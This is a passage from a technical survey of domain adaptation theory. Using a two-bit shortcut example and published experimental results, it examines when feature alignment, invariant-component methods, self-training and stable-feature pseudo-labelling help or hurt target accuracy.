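where $D_S^g$ and $D_T^g$ are the distributions of the features in the two domains, $d$ is a measure of their difference, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. The domain classifier supplies the estimate of $d$, just as it did when the developer only wanted to compute a bound. Other methods use a kernel distance, the Wasserstein distance, or a comparison of the features' means and covariances instead.

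### Which bit alignment keeps

In the two-bit example, the representation can keep both bits, only $A$, or only $C$. For each choice, the table gives the terms of the bound and the errors of the classifier with the lowest source error.

| $A$ in the target | Bits kept | Source error | Half the divergence | $\lambda$ | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the label | Both | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
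| | Only $A$ | 0.05 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| | Only $C$ | 0.10 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Constant at 0 | Both | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.175 | 0.50 |
| | Only $A$ | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| | Only $C$ | 0.10 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

If the shortcut $A$ is merely unrelated to the label in the target, no representation does better on the training objective than one that keeps only $A$, for any positive $\alpha$. The measurable part of the bound falls from 0.41 to 0.05, but $\lambda$ rises by almost as much, and the target error stays at 50%. Alignment also discards the core feature $C$, so retraining the network's last layer could no longer recover it.

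A reversed shortcut leads to the same choice, because reversing $A$ doesn't change how often it equals 1. In this case, $\lambda$ rises to 1 and the target error is 95%.

If the shortcut $A$ is constant in the target, its frequency differs between the domains, so alignment penalizes keeping it. A representation that keeps $A$ has $d = 0.50$, where $d$ is half the divergence, as in the bound. With $\alpha = 1$, the objective is 0.55 for $A$ and 0.10 for $C$, so alignment keeps $C$ and the target error drops from 50% to 10%. (For $\alpha$ between 0.06 and 0.36, the best representation is a single bit that equals 1 if either $C$ or $A$ does. Its target error is also 10%.) Alignment therefore helps when no patient in the new ward has a drain, but not when drains are equally common in both hospitals and no longer indicate the disease.

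### Why λ can rise

A classifier on top of a representation can only use what the representation retains. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* applies the basic bound to this smaller class, $\mathcal{H}_g = \{f \circ g\}$, and shows that

$$d_{\mathcal{H}_g \Delta \mathcal{H}_g} \le d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}, \qquad \lambda_{\mathcal{H}_g} \ge \lambda_{\mathcal{H}}.$$

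This follows because every classifier in $\mathcal{H}_g$ also belongs to $\mathcal{H}$. Restricting $\mathcal{H}$ to $\mathcal{H}_g$ cannot increase the divergence, which is a supremum over pairs of classifiers, and cannot decrease the joint error, which is a minimum over classifiers. Alignment methods search for representations that lower the divergence, but they do not control the joint error.

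The rise can occur even when the original inputs satisfy covariate shift. If $C$ always matched the label, the two bits together would determine the label by the same rule in both domains. But the probability of illness given $A = 1$ alone would still be 95% in the source and 50% in the target, because the inputs with $A = 1$ include different proportions of $C = 0$ and $C = 1$ in each domain.

Zhao and colleagues construct a case in which alignment turns an ideal problem into a hopeless one. The inputs are single numbers:

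- Source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 above −1/2.
- Target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 3/2.

The rule "1 between −1/2 and 3/2" makes no errors in either domain, so $\lambda = 0$ for the class of intervals. A representation that adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input makes both domains uniform between 0 and 1, so every measure of their difference is zero. But the source label is now 1 only in the upper half of that interval, and the target label is 1 only in the lower half. Any prediction is therefore right in one domain and wrong in the other, so the source and target errors of every classifier add up to 1, and a classifier with no source error has a target error of 100%. On the original inputs, the rule "1 above −1/2" also has no source error but is wrong on only half the target.

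The basic bound still holds here. It equals 1 for the perfect interval rule before alignment, when half the divergence is 1 and $\lambda$ is 0, and 1 for the source-trained classifier after alignment, when half the divergence is 0 and $\lambda$ is 1. The training objective includes the divergence but not $\lambda$. A representation that adds 1 to source inputs and replaces each target input $x$ with $2 - x$ would have aligned the domains correctly. It has the same zero divergence and zero source error, but its target error is also zero. Nothing in the source labels or the unlabelled target inputs distinguishes the two representations.

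*Support and Invertibility* gives a similar example in which the network only has to choose between two measurements. In the source they have opposite signs, in the target they have the same sign, and the label is 1 whenever the second is positive. Each measurement on its own is distributed identically in both domains and predicts the source labels perfectly. Choosing the second gives a target error of 0% and choosing the first gives 100%. (The printed text names the wrong measurement as the one that fails.)

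These failures involve a loss of information, which is why invertibility is in the paper's title. If one could reconstruct the input from the representation, and the classifier on top were flexible enough, $\lambda$ would not rise, but the divergence might not fall either. With all 16 classifiers on two bits, half the divergence stays at 0.36 under any invertible recoding of the four inputs. To reduce it, the representation has to merge inputs that a classifier could otherwise tell apart. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the map is invertible on each domain separately, but it merges every source point with the target point two units to its right.

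Zhao and colleagues also prove an upper bound that replaces $\lambda$ with the average gap between the two labelling functions. It resembles Ben-David and colleagues' first bound, but its divergence is restricted to the hypothesis class, and the proof requires the labelling functions to belong to that class. For the representation that keeps only $A$, the gap is $0.95 - 0.50 = 0.45$ and the bound is $0.05 + 0 + 0.45 = 0.50$. For $C$, the gap is zero and the bound is 0.10. Both bounds equal the actual target error, but measuring the gap requires target labels.

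### When the label proportions differ

Even without shortcuts, alignment can also fail when the two domains have different rates of illness. Suppose half the source patients are ill but only 10% of the target patients are. A classifier whose features have the same distribution in both domains must predict illness equally often in both, so it must misclassify some patients in at least one.

Zhao and colleagues turn this into a lower bound. They use the Jensen–Shannon distance $d_{JS}$, the square root of the average KL divergence (in bits) of two distributions from their midpoint. It lies between 0 and 1. If the label proportions differ at least as much as the features do by this measure, then

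$$\varepsilon_S(f \circ g) + \varepsilon_T(f \circ g) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(d_{JS}(Y_S, Y_T) - d_{JS}(D_S^g, D_T^g)\Big)^2,$$

where $Y_S$ and $Y_T$ are the distributions of the labels. The proof has four steps:

1. The predictions depend only on the features, so the distributions of predicted labels in the two domains are no further apart than the distributions of the features.
2. Within one domain, a classifier with error $\varepsilon$ can misjudge the share of 1s by at most $\varepsilon$. The distance between its predicted labels and the true ones is then at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.
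3. By the triangle inequality, going from the true source labels to the predicted ones, then to the predicted target labels and finally to the true ones gives $d_{JS}(Y_S, Y_T) \le \sqrt{\varepsilon_S} + d_{JS}(D_S^g, D_T^g) + \sqrt{\varepsilon_T}$.
4. The square of $\sqrt{\varepsilon_S} + \sqrt{\varepsilon_T}$ is at most $2(\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T)$, which gives the result.

If 50% of patients are ill in one domain and 10% in the other, and the features are perfectly aligned, the theorem puts the sum of the two errors at 7.3% or more. A direct argument gives a much higher bound. Perfect alignment means the classifier predicts illness for the same share $r$ of patients in both domains, so its errors are at least $|0.50 - r|$ and $|r - 0.10|$, which add up to at least 40%. A classifier with no source error would err on at least 40% of the target. Zhao and colleagues point out that using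 a separate feature extractor for each domain does not help, because the argument only concerns the extracted features.

The same difference in proportions can make alignment discard the core feature. In a ward where nobody has a drain and 10% are ill, $C$ equals 1 for 18% of patients, versus 50% in the source, so keeping only $C$ gives a half divergence of 0.32. When $\alpha$ exceeds 1.25, features that carry no information have the lowest total of source error and weighted divergence.

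The lower bound is trivial in the main example, because the classes are balanced in both domains and $d_{JS}(Y_S, Y_T)$ is therefore zero. The two errors of following $A$ still add up to 55%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is also trivial in the interval example, where the errors add up to 100%.

In tests of domain-adversarial training on four transfers between three collections of digit images with different class proportions, target accuracy rose quickly in the first ten or so iterations and then declined gradually, while source accuracy kept improving. The theorem gives reason to expect such a decline, but matching the wrong classes to each other could also cause it. A developer without target labels would see only the improving source accuracy and could not tell when to stop training.

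### Relaxed alignment

In 2019, Yifan Wu and colleagues proposed relaxing full alignment by requiring only that the density of the target features nowhere exceed $1 + \beta$ times that of the source features. The source may then contain features that are rare in the target, but not the other way round. If $C$ matched the label perfectly, and 50% of source patients and 10% of target patients were ill, the feature value "healthy" would be 1.8 times as common in the target as in the source. A $\beta$ of 0.8 would therefore be enough to allow $C$, which full alignment would rule out.

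The relaxation does not help exclude the shortcut $A$. When $A$ is unrelated to the label in the target, its frequency is the same in both domains, so it is allowed even at $\beta = 0$. When $A$ is constant at 0 in the target, that value is twice as common there as in the source, so full alignment ($\beta = 0$) excludes $A$, but any $\beta \geq 1$ allows it.

*Support and Invertibility* also argues that equality is too strict when the domains partly overlap, and gives examples where ordinary training on the source outperforms alignment. It proposes measuring only how fully the source covers the target inputs, and adds a term for the information that a non-invertible representation loses. The argument assumes covariate shift. In the two-bit example, the source covers every target input even when the shortcut is constant, so a criterion based only on coverage would not exclude $A$.

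### Aligning the features within each class

Domain-adversarial training compares the features of all source patients with those of all target patients. Comparing ill patients and healthy patients separately would reveal the shift in $A$, which equals 1 for 95% of ill patients in the source and 50% in the target. The target patients' labels are unknown, but a developer with several labelled source domains can make this comparison among those domains.

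Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023) build on this idea in *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation*. A conditionally invariant component is a feature whose distribution, given the label, is the same in every source domain and in the target. Core features, such as $C$, are defined the same way here. To find such components, they use the conditional invariant penalty, an existing method that minimises the average source error plus a penalty on differences between the sources' feature distributions within each class.

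This requires more than one source, because the method compares how each feature behaves across sources. Suppose the developer also has data from a second hospital, where $A$ matches the label 90% of the time. Following $A$ then has an average source error of 7.5%, so ordinary training on the pooled data would still favor $A$ over $C$. But $A$ equals 1 for 95% of ill patients in one hospital and 90% in the other, while $C$ doesn't vary between hospitals, so a strong enough penalty leaves only $C$. If the second hospital used drains exactly as the first does, the penalty would not affect $A$.

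The guarantee also allows the class proportions to change. For each source domain, let $w_y$ be the share of class $y$ in the target divided by its share in that source, and let $\hat w_y$ be an estimate of it. For a classifier $h = f \circ g$, Wu and colleagues prove that

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \bar\varepsilon_{\hat w}(h) + \overline{\max_y |w_y - \hat w_y|} + \Psi_g.$$

The first term is the source error with each example weighted by $\hat w_y$. Bars denote averages over the source domains. The rate at which a classifier on the features gives a particular label to members of a class can differ between a source and the target, and $\Psi_g$ is the largest such difference over all sources, classes and classifiers.

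This holds because the target error is the sum over classes of the class's share times its error rate. With the right weights, the weighted source error is the same sum with the source's error rates in place of the target's. The two domains' rates for each class differ by at most $\Psi_g$. In the two-bit example with the original source, the classes are balanced and all weights are 1. Keeping $A$ gives $\Psi_g = 0.95 - 0.50 = 0.45$ and a bound of 0.50, while keeping $C$ gives $\Psi_g = 0$ and a bound of 0.10. Both bounds equal the true target errors, so they rank the two choices correctly.

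An invariant feature also lets us estimate the weights from unlabelled target data. If a share $q$ of target patients are ill and $C$ equals 1 for 18% of all target patients, then $0.18 = 0.9\,q + 0.1\,(1 - q)$, so $q = 0.10$. The weights are $0.10/0.50 = 0.2$ for the ill and $0.90/0.50 = 1.8$ for the healthy. If $A$ equals 1 for half the target patients, the same calculation with $A$ would give $q = 0.50$, whatever the true share was.

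The remaining obstacle is $\Psi_g$, which compares labelled source data with an unlabelled target. Wu and colleagues bound it by assuming that the domains differ only in the average feature values of each class, that the noise is normally distributed, and that the target differs from the sources in directions along which the sources already differ from one another. The number of sources must grow at least in proportion to the number of such directions. Under these conditions, a feature that is stable across the sources is also stable in the target. The assumption about directions is plausible if the new hospital differs from the old ones in the ways they differ from each other, but it does not hold in the A-world, where the edge of the lung becomes unreadable for the first time.

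Relying on invariant features can also increase target error, because a feature that varies between the sources may still be useful in the target. In a further simplified model, Wu and colleagues prove that this increase shrinks exponentially as the number of invariant measurements grows.

### Using an invariant classifier to test another

A developer who trusts one invariant classifier can use it to check others. Let $h_{\text{inv}}$ be such a classifier and assume that the class proportions do not change. Wu and colleagues prove that for every classifier $h$,

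$$\Big|\big[\varepsilon_T(h) - \varepsilon_S(h)\big] - \big[\varepsilon_T(h, h_{\text{inv}}) - \varepsilon_S(h, h_{\text{inv}})\big]\Big| \le 2\,\varepsilon_S(h_{\text{inv}}).$$

By the triangle inequality, the error of $h$ in each domain differs from its rate of disagreement with $h_{\text{inv}}$ by at most the error of $h_{\text{inv}}$. The error of $h_{\text{inv}}$ is the same in both domains, which accounts for the factor of 2.

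In the two-bit example, let $h_{\text{inv}}$ follow $C$. The classifier that follows $A$ disagrees with it on 14% of the source and 50% of the target, so its target error lies within 0.20 of $0.05 + (0.50 - 0.14) = 0.41$. The upper limit, 0.61, is the same as the basic bound. From the lower limit, which is new, the developer learns without any target labels that a classifier with a source error of 5% has a target error of at least 21%. The classifier that follows $C$ has zero disagreement with $h_{\text{inv}}$, so its upper limit is $0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30$, and the limits now rank the two classifiers correctly.

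All of this depends on having the right invariant classifier. In the A-world, the unlabelled data are the same, so a developer who trusted $C$ would again conclude that a classifier that follows $A$ errs at least 21% of the time, although its true error there is 5%.

If $h_{\text{inv}}$ is inaccurate, the margin of twice its error is too wide to be useful. Wu and colleagues therefore restrict the test to inputs on which $h_{\text{inv}}$ does well. They state this result for any subset of inputs, but it holds only if membership in the subset depends on the invariant features alone. For example, on the inputs where $C$ and $A$ agree, a classifier that follows $C$ has a source error of 0.6%. A classifier that follows $A$ makes the same predictions on these inputs, so the result would limit its target error on them to 1.7%, but the true error is 10%. The experiments avoid this problem because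 they select inputs by the invariant classifier's confidence.

### Aligning the new features together with the invariant ones

Wu and colleagues also use invariant components to repair alignment. Their method, JointDIP, requires the new features and the invariant ones to have the same joint distribution in source and target. $A$ alone passes the ordinary test, but the pair $(A, C)$ fails the joint one, because the two bits disagree on 14% of source inputs and on 50% of target inputs, or 86% of target inputs if the shortcut is reversed. $C$ paired with itself matches in both cases, so JointDIP keeps $C$ and the target error is 10%. In effect, $C$ stands in for the missing target labels. If the developer wrongly took $A$ for the invariant component, the same test would reject $C$.

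The accompanying theorem concerns label-flipping features, whose correlation with the label has opposite signs in the two domains. It assumes balanced classes and inputs that equal a class average plus noise with the same distribution in every domain. Ordinary alignment with linear features can then match the source's ill patients to the target's healthy ones. JointDIP cannot do this if the average of the invariant features differs between every pair of classes, and its target error is at most that of the best classifier on those features, provided the representation is large enough to include them.

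In this model, whenever a feature becomes unrelated to the label, the two separate humps in its overall distribution merge into one, which alignment would detect. A binary shortcut like $A$ can become pure noise without changing its overall distribution, so the theorem does not cover the main version of the two-bit example, although the method succeeds on it.

### How the methods compare in experiments

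Wu and colleagues compared these methods on simulated data and four image collections. In the simulations and the digit and face tasks, ordinary training and alignment used a single source domain. The researchers chose this domain so that any label-flipping feature reversed between it and the target. On the slides and drawings, all methods used several sources. The table shows target accuracy.

| Task | Ordinary training | Alignment | Conditional penalty | JointDIP |
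|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, every feature shifts, none invariant | 56.1% | 87.6% | 55.9% | 86.8% |
| Simulated, some features flip, some invariant | 58.9% | 34.5% | 81.8% | 85.4% |
| Rotated digits with a white bar that flips | 87.8% | 91.0% | 89.1% | 93.5% |
| Smiling faces, open mouth flips | 77.7% | 82.0% | 76.6% | 87.3% |
| Tumour slides from a new hospital (Camelyon17) | 70.3% | 81.2% | 71.1% | 82.7% |
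| Furniture or mammal, infographics as target | 64.7% | 75.9% | 64.9% | 66.0% |

The first two rows agree with the theory. Alignment corrects a shift that moves all inputs in the same way, and the conditional penalty is useless when no feature is invariant. When some features flip, alignment does worse than guessing. Aligning the target with all the sources at once, instead of with only one, raised accuracy in the second task from 34.5% to 82.0%, because the flipped features also conflict among the sources.

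The white bar is a reversed shortcut. In the source, it appears on 90% of the images of one class and 10% of the other, and these rates are swapped in the target, so its overall frequency is the same in both domains. Alignment still did better than ordinary training, and the aligned network started to rely on the bar only when Wu and colleagues made the alignment penalty large. The digit's shape determines the label in this task, so the network can reach a low source error without the bar, whereas in the two-bit example $A$ is the better predictor.

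The test for failing classifiers also worked well on the digits, where the invariant classifier was over 90% accurate and the calculated upper limit on an aligned classifier's accuracy was close to the true value. In the simulation with flipped features, the invariant classifier was only about 80% accurate and the limit was far too high. When Wu and colleagues considered only the inputs on which the invariant classifier was most confident, the limit fell below 50% for some aligned classifiers, a sign that those classifiers had flipped the labels.

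The evidence for JointDIP is weaker on real images. On the tumour slides, its lead over plain alignment is small compared with the variation between runs. Both methods used colour augmentation, which ordinary training and the conditional penalty did not. Wu and colleagues also aligned the features with the balanced test slides, without using their labels, instead of a larger collection in which most slides showed no tumour. This raised plain alignment to 88.7% and JointDIP to 91.9%. The improvement fits the lower bound on aligning domains with different class proportions, though the two sets of slides may differ in other ways. With infographics as the target, JointDIP was ten points behind plain alignment, whose results varied widely between runs.

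One simulation tested the correction for class proportions. The classes were balanced in the sources, but one class made up 90% of the target. Weighting the classes raised the conditional penalty's target accuracy from 75.7% to 90.4%. Always predicting the larger class would have achieved 90%, and the weighted classifier's accuracy on the balanced source was 50.3%, so it was predicting the larger class almost every time. Combining the weights with alignment gave 92.1%, while weighting without first finding invariant features gave 54.1%.

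## Using unlabelled target data under stronger assumptions

In self-training, a developer has the classifier label the target inputs and then trains on these pseudo-labels, instead of aligning the two domains. Self-training can't do better than the limit of 0.29 for the two worlds with identical data unless a further assumption rules out one of those worlds. Several methods make such an assumption, and some of them can then guarantee a low target error or determine it exactly.

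### When self-training removes a shortcut

*Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2020) proves that self-training can make a linear classifier stop using a shortcut even when the domains are far apart. In the paper's model of the target domain, the label is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The core features $x_1$ depend on the label. The shortcut features $x_2$ are normally distributed with mean zero and are independent of both the label and $x_1$. The classifier computes a score $t = w_1 \cdot x_1 + w_2 \cdot x_2$ and predicts its sign.

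Starting from weights learned on the source, the learner minimises the entropy of its predictions on the target, a measure of how unsure they are. Chen and colleagues replace the entropy with a simpler function that behaves similarly:

$$L(w) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_T}\left[e^{-|t|}\right].$$

This loss uses no labels and is small when the scores are far from zero in either direction. The learner rescales the weights to length 1 after each step, since it could otherwise lower the loss just by enlarging them. The procedure is equivalent to pseudo-labelling in which the classifier relabels the target data after every step.

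The main theorem makes assumptions about both the data and the starting classifier. The core features must follow a mixture of distributions, each with a single peak that is neither too wide nor too narrow in any direction. Formally, each distribution is log-concave and log-smooth, which limits the curvature of its log-density from both sides. Some classifier that uses only $x_1$ must have a low loss, so the peaks must lie well away from the decision boundary. The starting classifier must also have a low loss on the target, core weights of length at least 1/2, and a shortcut contribution to the score whose variance is at most about 0.03. Self-training then reduces the shortcut weights below any chosen $\epsilon$ in a number of steps proportional to $\log(1/\epsilon)$. The number of unlabelled examples required grows as $1/\epsilon^4$.

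This theorem concerns the weights and does not bound the final target error. A second theorem covers accuracy when there is a single core feature with a normal distribution in each class. It guarantees that self-training reaches the best linear classifier if the starting classifier is accurate enough on the target. Under the theorem's formula, that classifier's target error can be at most about 0.8%, even in the most favourable case.

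### Why lowering entropy can shrink the shortcut

A shortcut with two values shows the mechanism. Suppose that an ill patient's core features contribute $m > 0$ to the score, and that the shortcut adds or subtracts $s$ with equal probability. If $m > s$, the average loss is

$$\tfrac12\left(e^{-(m+s)} + e^{-(m-s)}\right) = e^{-m}\cosh s,$$

which increases with $s$, so minimising the loss shrinks the shortcut's contribution. If $m < s$, the average loss is $e^{-s}\cosh m$. This decreases as $s$ grows, so minimising it strengthens the shortcut.

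Chen and colleagues make the same comparison in their proof for a normally distributed shortcut. The curve $e^{-|t|}$ is convex on each side of zero, so spreading out scores that lie well to one side raises their average loss. But the curve has a sharp peak at zero, so spreading out scores near zero lowers their average loss.

The overall effect depends on the mix of patients. Suppose 80% of the films are clear, with $m = 2$, 20% are faint, with $m = 1$, and $s = 1.1$. The classifier is wrong on half the faint films, so its target error is 10%. Increasing $s$ raises the loss at a rate of 0.18 on clear films and lowers it at a rate of 0.51 on faint ones. Weighted by the films' shares, the increase (0.14) outweighs the decrease (0.10), so gradient descent reduces $s$. Once $s$ is below 1, the classifier makes no errors.

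Now suppose the clear films had $m = 4$. The classifier would be just as accurate and more confident, but the weighted rate for clear films would be only 0.02, and $s$ would grow. Chen and colleagues give a similar example to explain why they require smooth peaks. Very confident predictions have almost no gradient, so some films must also fall between very clear and very faint.

### A classifier that confirms itself

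In the two-bit example, code both bits as $\pm 1$ and give $C$ the weight $u$ and $A$ the weight $v$. In the target, the bits agree half the time, so the loss for positive weights is

$$\tfrac12\left(e^{-(u+v)} + e^{-|u-v|}\right).$$

Exchanging $u$ and $v$ leaves this unchanged, so self-training strengthens whichever bit had the larger weight at the start. A classifier fitted to the source weights each bit by its log-odds of being right, which is $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ for $C$ and $\ln 19 \approx 2.9$ for $A$. It therefore follows $A$ from the start and ends up using only $A$. Its pseudo-labels are the values of $A$, so a new classifier can fit them perfectly by following $A$. The target error stays at 50% while the predictions become more confident.

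If the starting classifier gave $C$ the larger weight, self-training would remove $A$ from the score. But the predictions would already follow $C$, so the error would stay at 10%. Self-training can improve on the starting classifier only if the core feature varies in strength, as it does in the example with clear and faint films.

Chen and colleagues tested entropy minimisation on image data with neural networks. The table gives target accuracy.

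| Task (shortcut) | Before self-training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gender in CelebA (hair colour) | 81% | 88% |
| Digits 0–4 or 5–9 (colour) | 94% | 96% |
| Ten digits (colour set by the digit in 95% of source images) | 82% | 91% |
| Ten digits (colour set by the digit in 97% of source images) | 72% | 67% |

In the CelebA source data, all the men were blond and none of the women were. The 57,000 target images kept the natural relation between hair colour and gender, so the shortcut was weaker there. It still wasn't independent of the label, although the theorem requires independence.

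On the task with two groups of digits, self-training corrected 349 of 10,000 test predictions and made 86 correct ones wrong. In 271 of the corrected cases, the scores varied less with colour and their average moved further from zero, as the theory predicts.

The last two rows show that the result depends heavily on the starting classifier. A small increase in the shortcut's reliability turned a gain of nine points into a loss of five. In the failing case, the classifier's source accuracy was 98%, so a developer without target labels would have had no obvious reason to expect the loss. The successful runs also started far below the 99.2% accuracy that the second theorem requires. Its condition is therefore much stricter than necessary, at least for these networks, but the theory does not establish how far it can be relaxed.

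### Relearning the shortcut from a stable feature

A developer who already knows a reliable feature can avoid this circularity by using that feature to label the target and a different one to learn from the labels. Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, show that this can turn even a reversed shortcut into useful information. They call the reliable feature $X_S$ stable and the shortcut $X_U$ unstable, and make three assumptions:

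- Stability: the probability of the label given $X_S$ is the same in every domain.
- Complementarity: within a domain, $X_S$ and $X_U$ are independent given the label.
- Informativeness: $X_S$ helps to predict the label in the target.

Let $\hat Y$ be a pseudo-label computed from $X_S$ alone, and let $\epsilon_0$ and $\epsilon_1$ be its accuracy on true 0s and true 1s. By complementarity, these accuracies do not depend on $X_U$, so

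$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid X_U) = \epsilon_1\,P(Y=1 \mid X_U) + (1-\epsilon_0)\,\big(1 - P(Y=1 \mid X_U)\big).$$

Solving for the probability of the true label gives

$$P(Y=1 \mid X_U) = \frac{P(\hat Y = 1 \mid X_U) + \epsilon_0 - 1}{\epsilon_0 + \epsilon_1 - 1}.$$

Informativeness guarantees that the denominator is positive. Everything on the right can be estimated without target labels, because stability lets the developer calculate the two accuracies from the relation between $X_S$ and the label in the source. The last step combines the two features by adding their log-odds and subtracting the log-odds of the label itself:

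$$\operatorname{logit} P(Y=1 \mid X_S, X_U) = \operatorname{logit} P(Y=1 \mid X_S) + \operatorname{logit} P(Y=1 \mid X_U) - \operatorname{logit} P(Y=1).$$

Eastwood and colleagues prove that the result converges to the best possible classifier on both features as the unlabelled target sample grows, provided that the model trained on the pseudo-labels also converges.

Consider the two-bit example with a reversed shortcut, and use $C$ as the pseudo-label. It is right 90% of the time in each class, so the denominator is 0.80. The developer observes that $C$ and $A$ agree on 14% of target inputs. The formula gives the probability that $A$ matches the label as

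$$\frac{0.14 - 0.10}{0.80} = 0.05,$$

which is correct. If both bits are 1, the log-odds are $+2.2$ from $C$ and $-2.9$ from $A$, so the combined classifier predicts 0. It always predicts the opposite of $A$, and its target error is 5%, compared with 10% for following $C$.

Without the correction for wrong pseudo-labels, the developer would take 0.14 as the probability that $A$ is right, and the log-odds from $A$ would be $-1.8$. The classifier would then follow $C$ whenever $A$ and $C$ conflicted, and its error would stay at 10%.

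If the shortcut is unrelated to the label, the bits agree half the time and the formula gives $(0.50 - 0.10)/0.80 = 0.50$. The method then ignores $A$ and errs 10% of the time. It also gives the target error of following $A$ as exactly 50%. The earlier comparison with an invariant classifier did not assume complementarity, so it could only bound that error between 21% and 61%.

A weak stable feature is enough in principle but needs more data, because the division magnifies sampling errors. With 1,000 unlabelled inputs from the reversed target, a developer can estimate the reliability of $A$ to within about 3 percentage points at 95% confidence. If $C$ were right only 55% of the time, the margin of error would be 31 points.

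### When the assumptions fail

Unlabelled data cannot confirm that $C$ is the stable feature. In the A-world, where $C$ has become a coin flip, the two bits also agree half the time, so the method would discard $A$ and follow $C$. Its error would be 50%, although 5% is achievable.

Complementarity fails if the two features tend to be wrong on the same patients. This is plausible for X-rays, because a small pneumothorax is both harder to see and less likely to need a drain. Suppose $C$ is wrong for 10% of target patients in each class, and $A$ is wrong for those same patients and another 10%. $A$ and $C$ agree on 90% of inputs, so the formula gives $(0.90 - 0.10)/0.80 = 1$. This implies that $A$ is always right, so the method predicts using $A$ and has an error of 20%, compared with 10% for $C$.

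Eastwood and colleagues show by example that any other method would also need some such assumption. Let $X_S$ and $X_U$ be independent coin flips. The label might be 1 exactly when both are 1, or exactly when $X_S$ is 1 and $X_U$ is 0. The inputs have the same distribution in both cases, and so does the label given $X_S$, but when $X_S$ is 1, $X_U$ predicts opposite labels in the two cases.

Their definition of stability also differs from that of a core feature, whose distribution given the label stays the same across domains. If only 10% of patients in the new ward are ill, $C$ still matches the label 90% of the time in each class. But only half the patients with $C = 1$ are ill, compared with 90% in the source, so $C$ is no longer stable.

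### Results with relearned shortcuts

In their experiments, Eastwood and colleagues learned the stable features from several training environments. The middle column of the table shows the accuracy with those features alone.

| Target | Ordinary training | Stable features only | With the shortcut relearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, shortcut reversed | 9.9% | 74.7% | 89.2% |
| Simulated, complementarity violated | 11.6% | 74.9% | 88.6% |
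| Coloured digits, colour reversed | 27.9% | 70.6% | 88.1% |
| PACS photographs | 93.0% | 93.7% | 95.8% |
| PACS art | 79.3% | 78.1% | 80.4% |
| PACS cartoons | 74.3% | 73.7% | 76.6% |
| PACS sketches | 65.4% | 69.7% | 71.8% |
| Tumour slides (Camelyon17) | 90.2% | 89.8% | 90.3% |

Relearning the shortcut came close to the best achievable accuracy of 90% in the simulations, and to the 89.9% that a model trained on labelled target data reached on the digits. A single round on the digits reached 78.0% without correction and 83.4% after correcting for wrong pseudo-labels. Calibrating the stable classifier's probabilities and repeating the procedure for five rounds raised this to 88.7%, although the guarantee covers only one round.

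The second row suggests that the method can work despite some dependence between the features. Eastwood and colleagues argue informally that the correction usually helps even then, but they have no proof that it works under a weaker condition.

Adaptation on the coloured digits depended partly on target labels, because the researchers used labelled target data to choose the settings for the initial training. They acknowledge that this practice, though common on the benchmark, is far from ideal. On the tumour slides, adaptation brought no gain. Ordinary training of a pretrained network, with a lower learning rate and early stopping, improved by about 20 points over previously reported results and did as well as the methods designed for stability.

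The same experiments show that retraining a classifier on its own pseudo-labels can reinforce its errors. When the relationship between colour and label was fully reversed, an ordinary classifier was right on 7.6% of the digits, and retraining all its layers this way reduced its accuracy to 0%. The same retraining raised a stable classifier's accuracy from 69.4% to 98.2%. But when colour was unrelated to the label, it lowered the stable classifier's accuracy from 69.9% to 63.5%, whereas the corrected method stayed at 69.2%.

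### Classes that form connected clusters

Other guarantees use assumptions about which inputs belong together. Many self-training methods require a classifier to give the same prediction when someone crops, recolours or slightly perturbs an image. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, call two inputs neighbours if such changes can turn both into the same input. They assume expansion: within each class $i$, any set of inputs $V$ up to a certain size has a neighbourhood $\mathcal{N}(V)$ that is at least $c > 1$ times as probable,

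$$P_i(\mathcal{N}(V)) \ge \min\{c\,P_i(V),\, 1\}.$$

A further assumption is that the permitted changes rarely alter the true label. The correctly labelled neighbours of a set of wrongly pseudo-labelled inputs then have at least $c - 1$ times that set's probability, so a classifier that must give neighbours the same label will tend to correct the errors.

This works only if most pseudo-labels in the target are correct to begin with. Cai, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift*, removed that requirement. They divide the inputs into clusters, each with a source part and a target part that share one label. A teacher, trained on the source, must favour the correct label in the source part of every cluster by a margin of at least $\gamma$, but may be entirely wrong in the target. The learner picks the classifier that agrees most often with the teacher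 on the source, among those that contradict themselves on neighbouring inputs with probability at most $\mu$. If the true labels also meet that limit and expansion holds within each cluster for sets of up to half its probability, then

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \max\left(\frac{c+1}{c-1},\, 3\right)\frac{8 r \mu}{\gamma},$$

where $r$ is the largest ratio of a cluster's target share to its source share.

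This bound contains neither a divergence nor $\lambda$, but it is small only when $\mu$ is very small. If $c = 1.5$ (the value for one mixture of normal distributions), $r = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, a $\mu$ of 0.1% gives a bound of 4.4%. The bound exceeds 50%, the error rate of guessing, once $\mu$ is above about 1.1%, and it reaches 100% when $\mu$ is 2.25%.

Whether the theorem covers a shortcut depends on the permitted changes. Suppose $C$ always matches the label and the developer trains with copies of each X-ray in which software has added or removed the drain. X-rays with the same $C$ then form one cluster whatever the value of $A$, and a classifier that relies entirely on $A$ is an adequate teacher. It is right on 95% of each cluster in the source, so $\gamma = 0.90$, and the bound can be made as small as we like because changing $A$ never changes the true label. The learner has to ignore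 $A$, so it matches the teacher best by following $C$.

If the permitted changes affect neither bit, each of the four inputs is its own cluster. The teacher is then wrong on every cluster where the bits conflict, and the theorem does not apply. If the changes blur the edge of the lung but preserve the drain, they connect ill patients to healthy ones and $\mu$ is large. Choosing the changes therefore requires knowing which feature is the shortcut.

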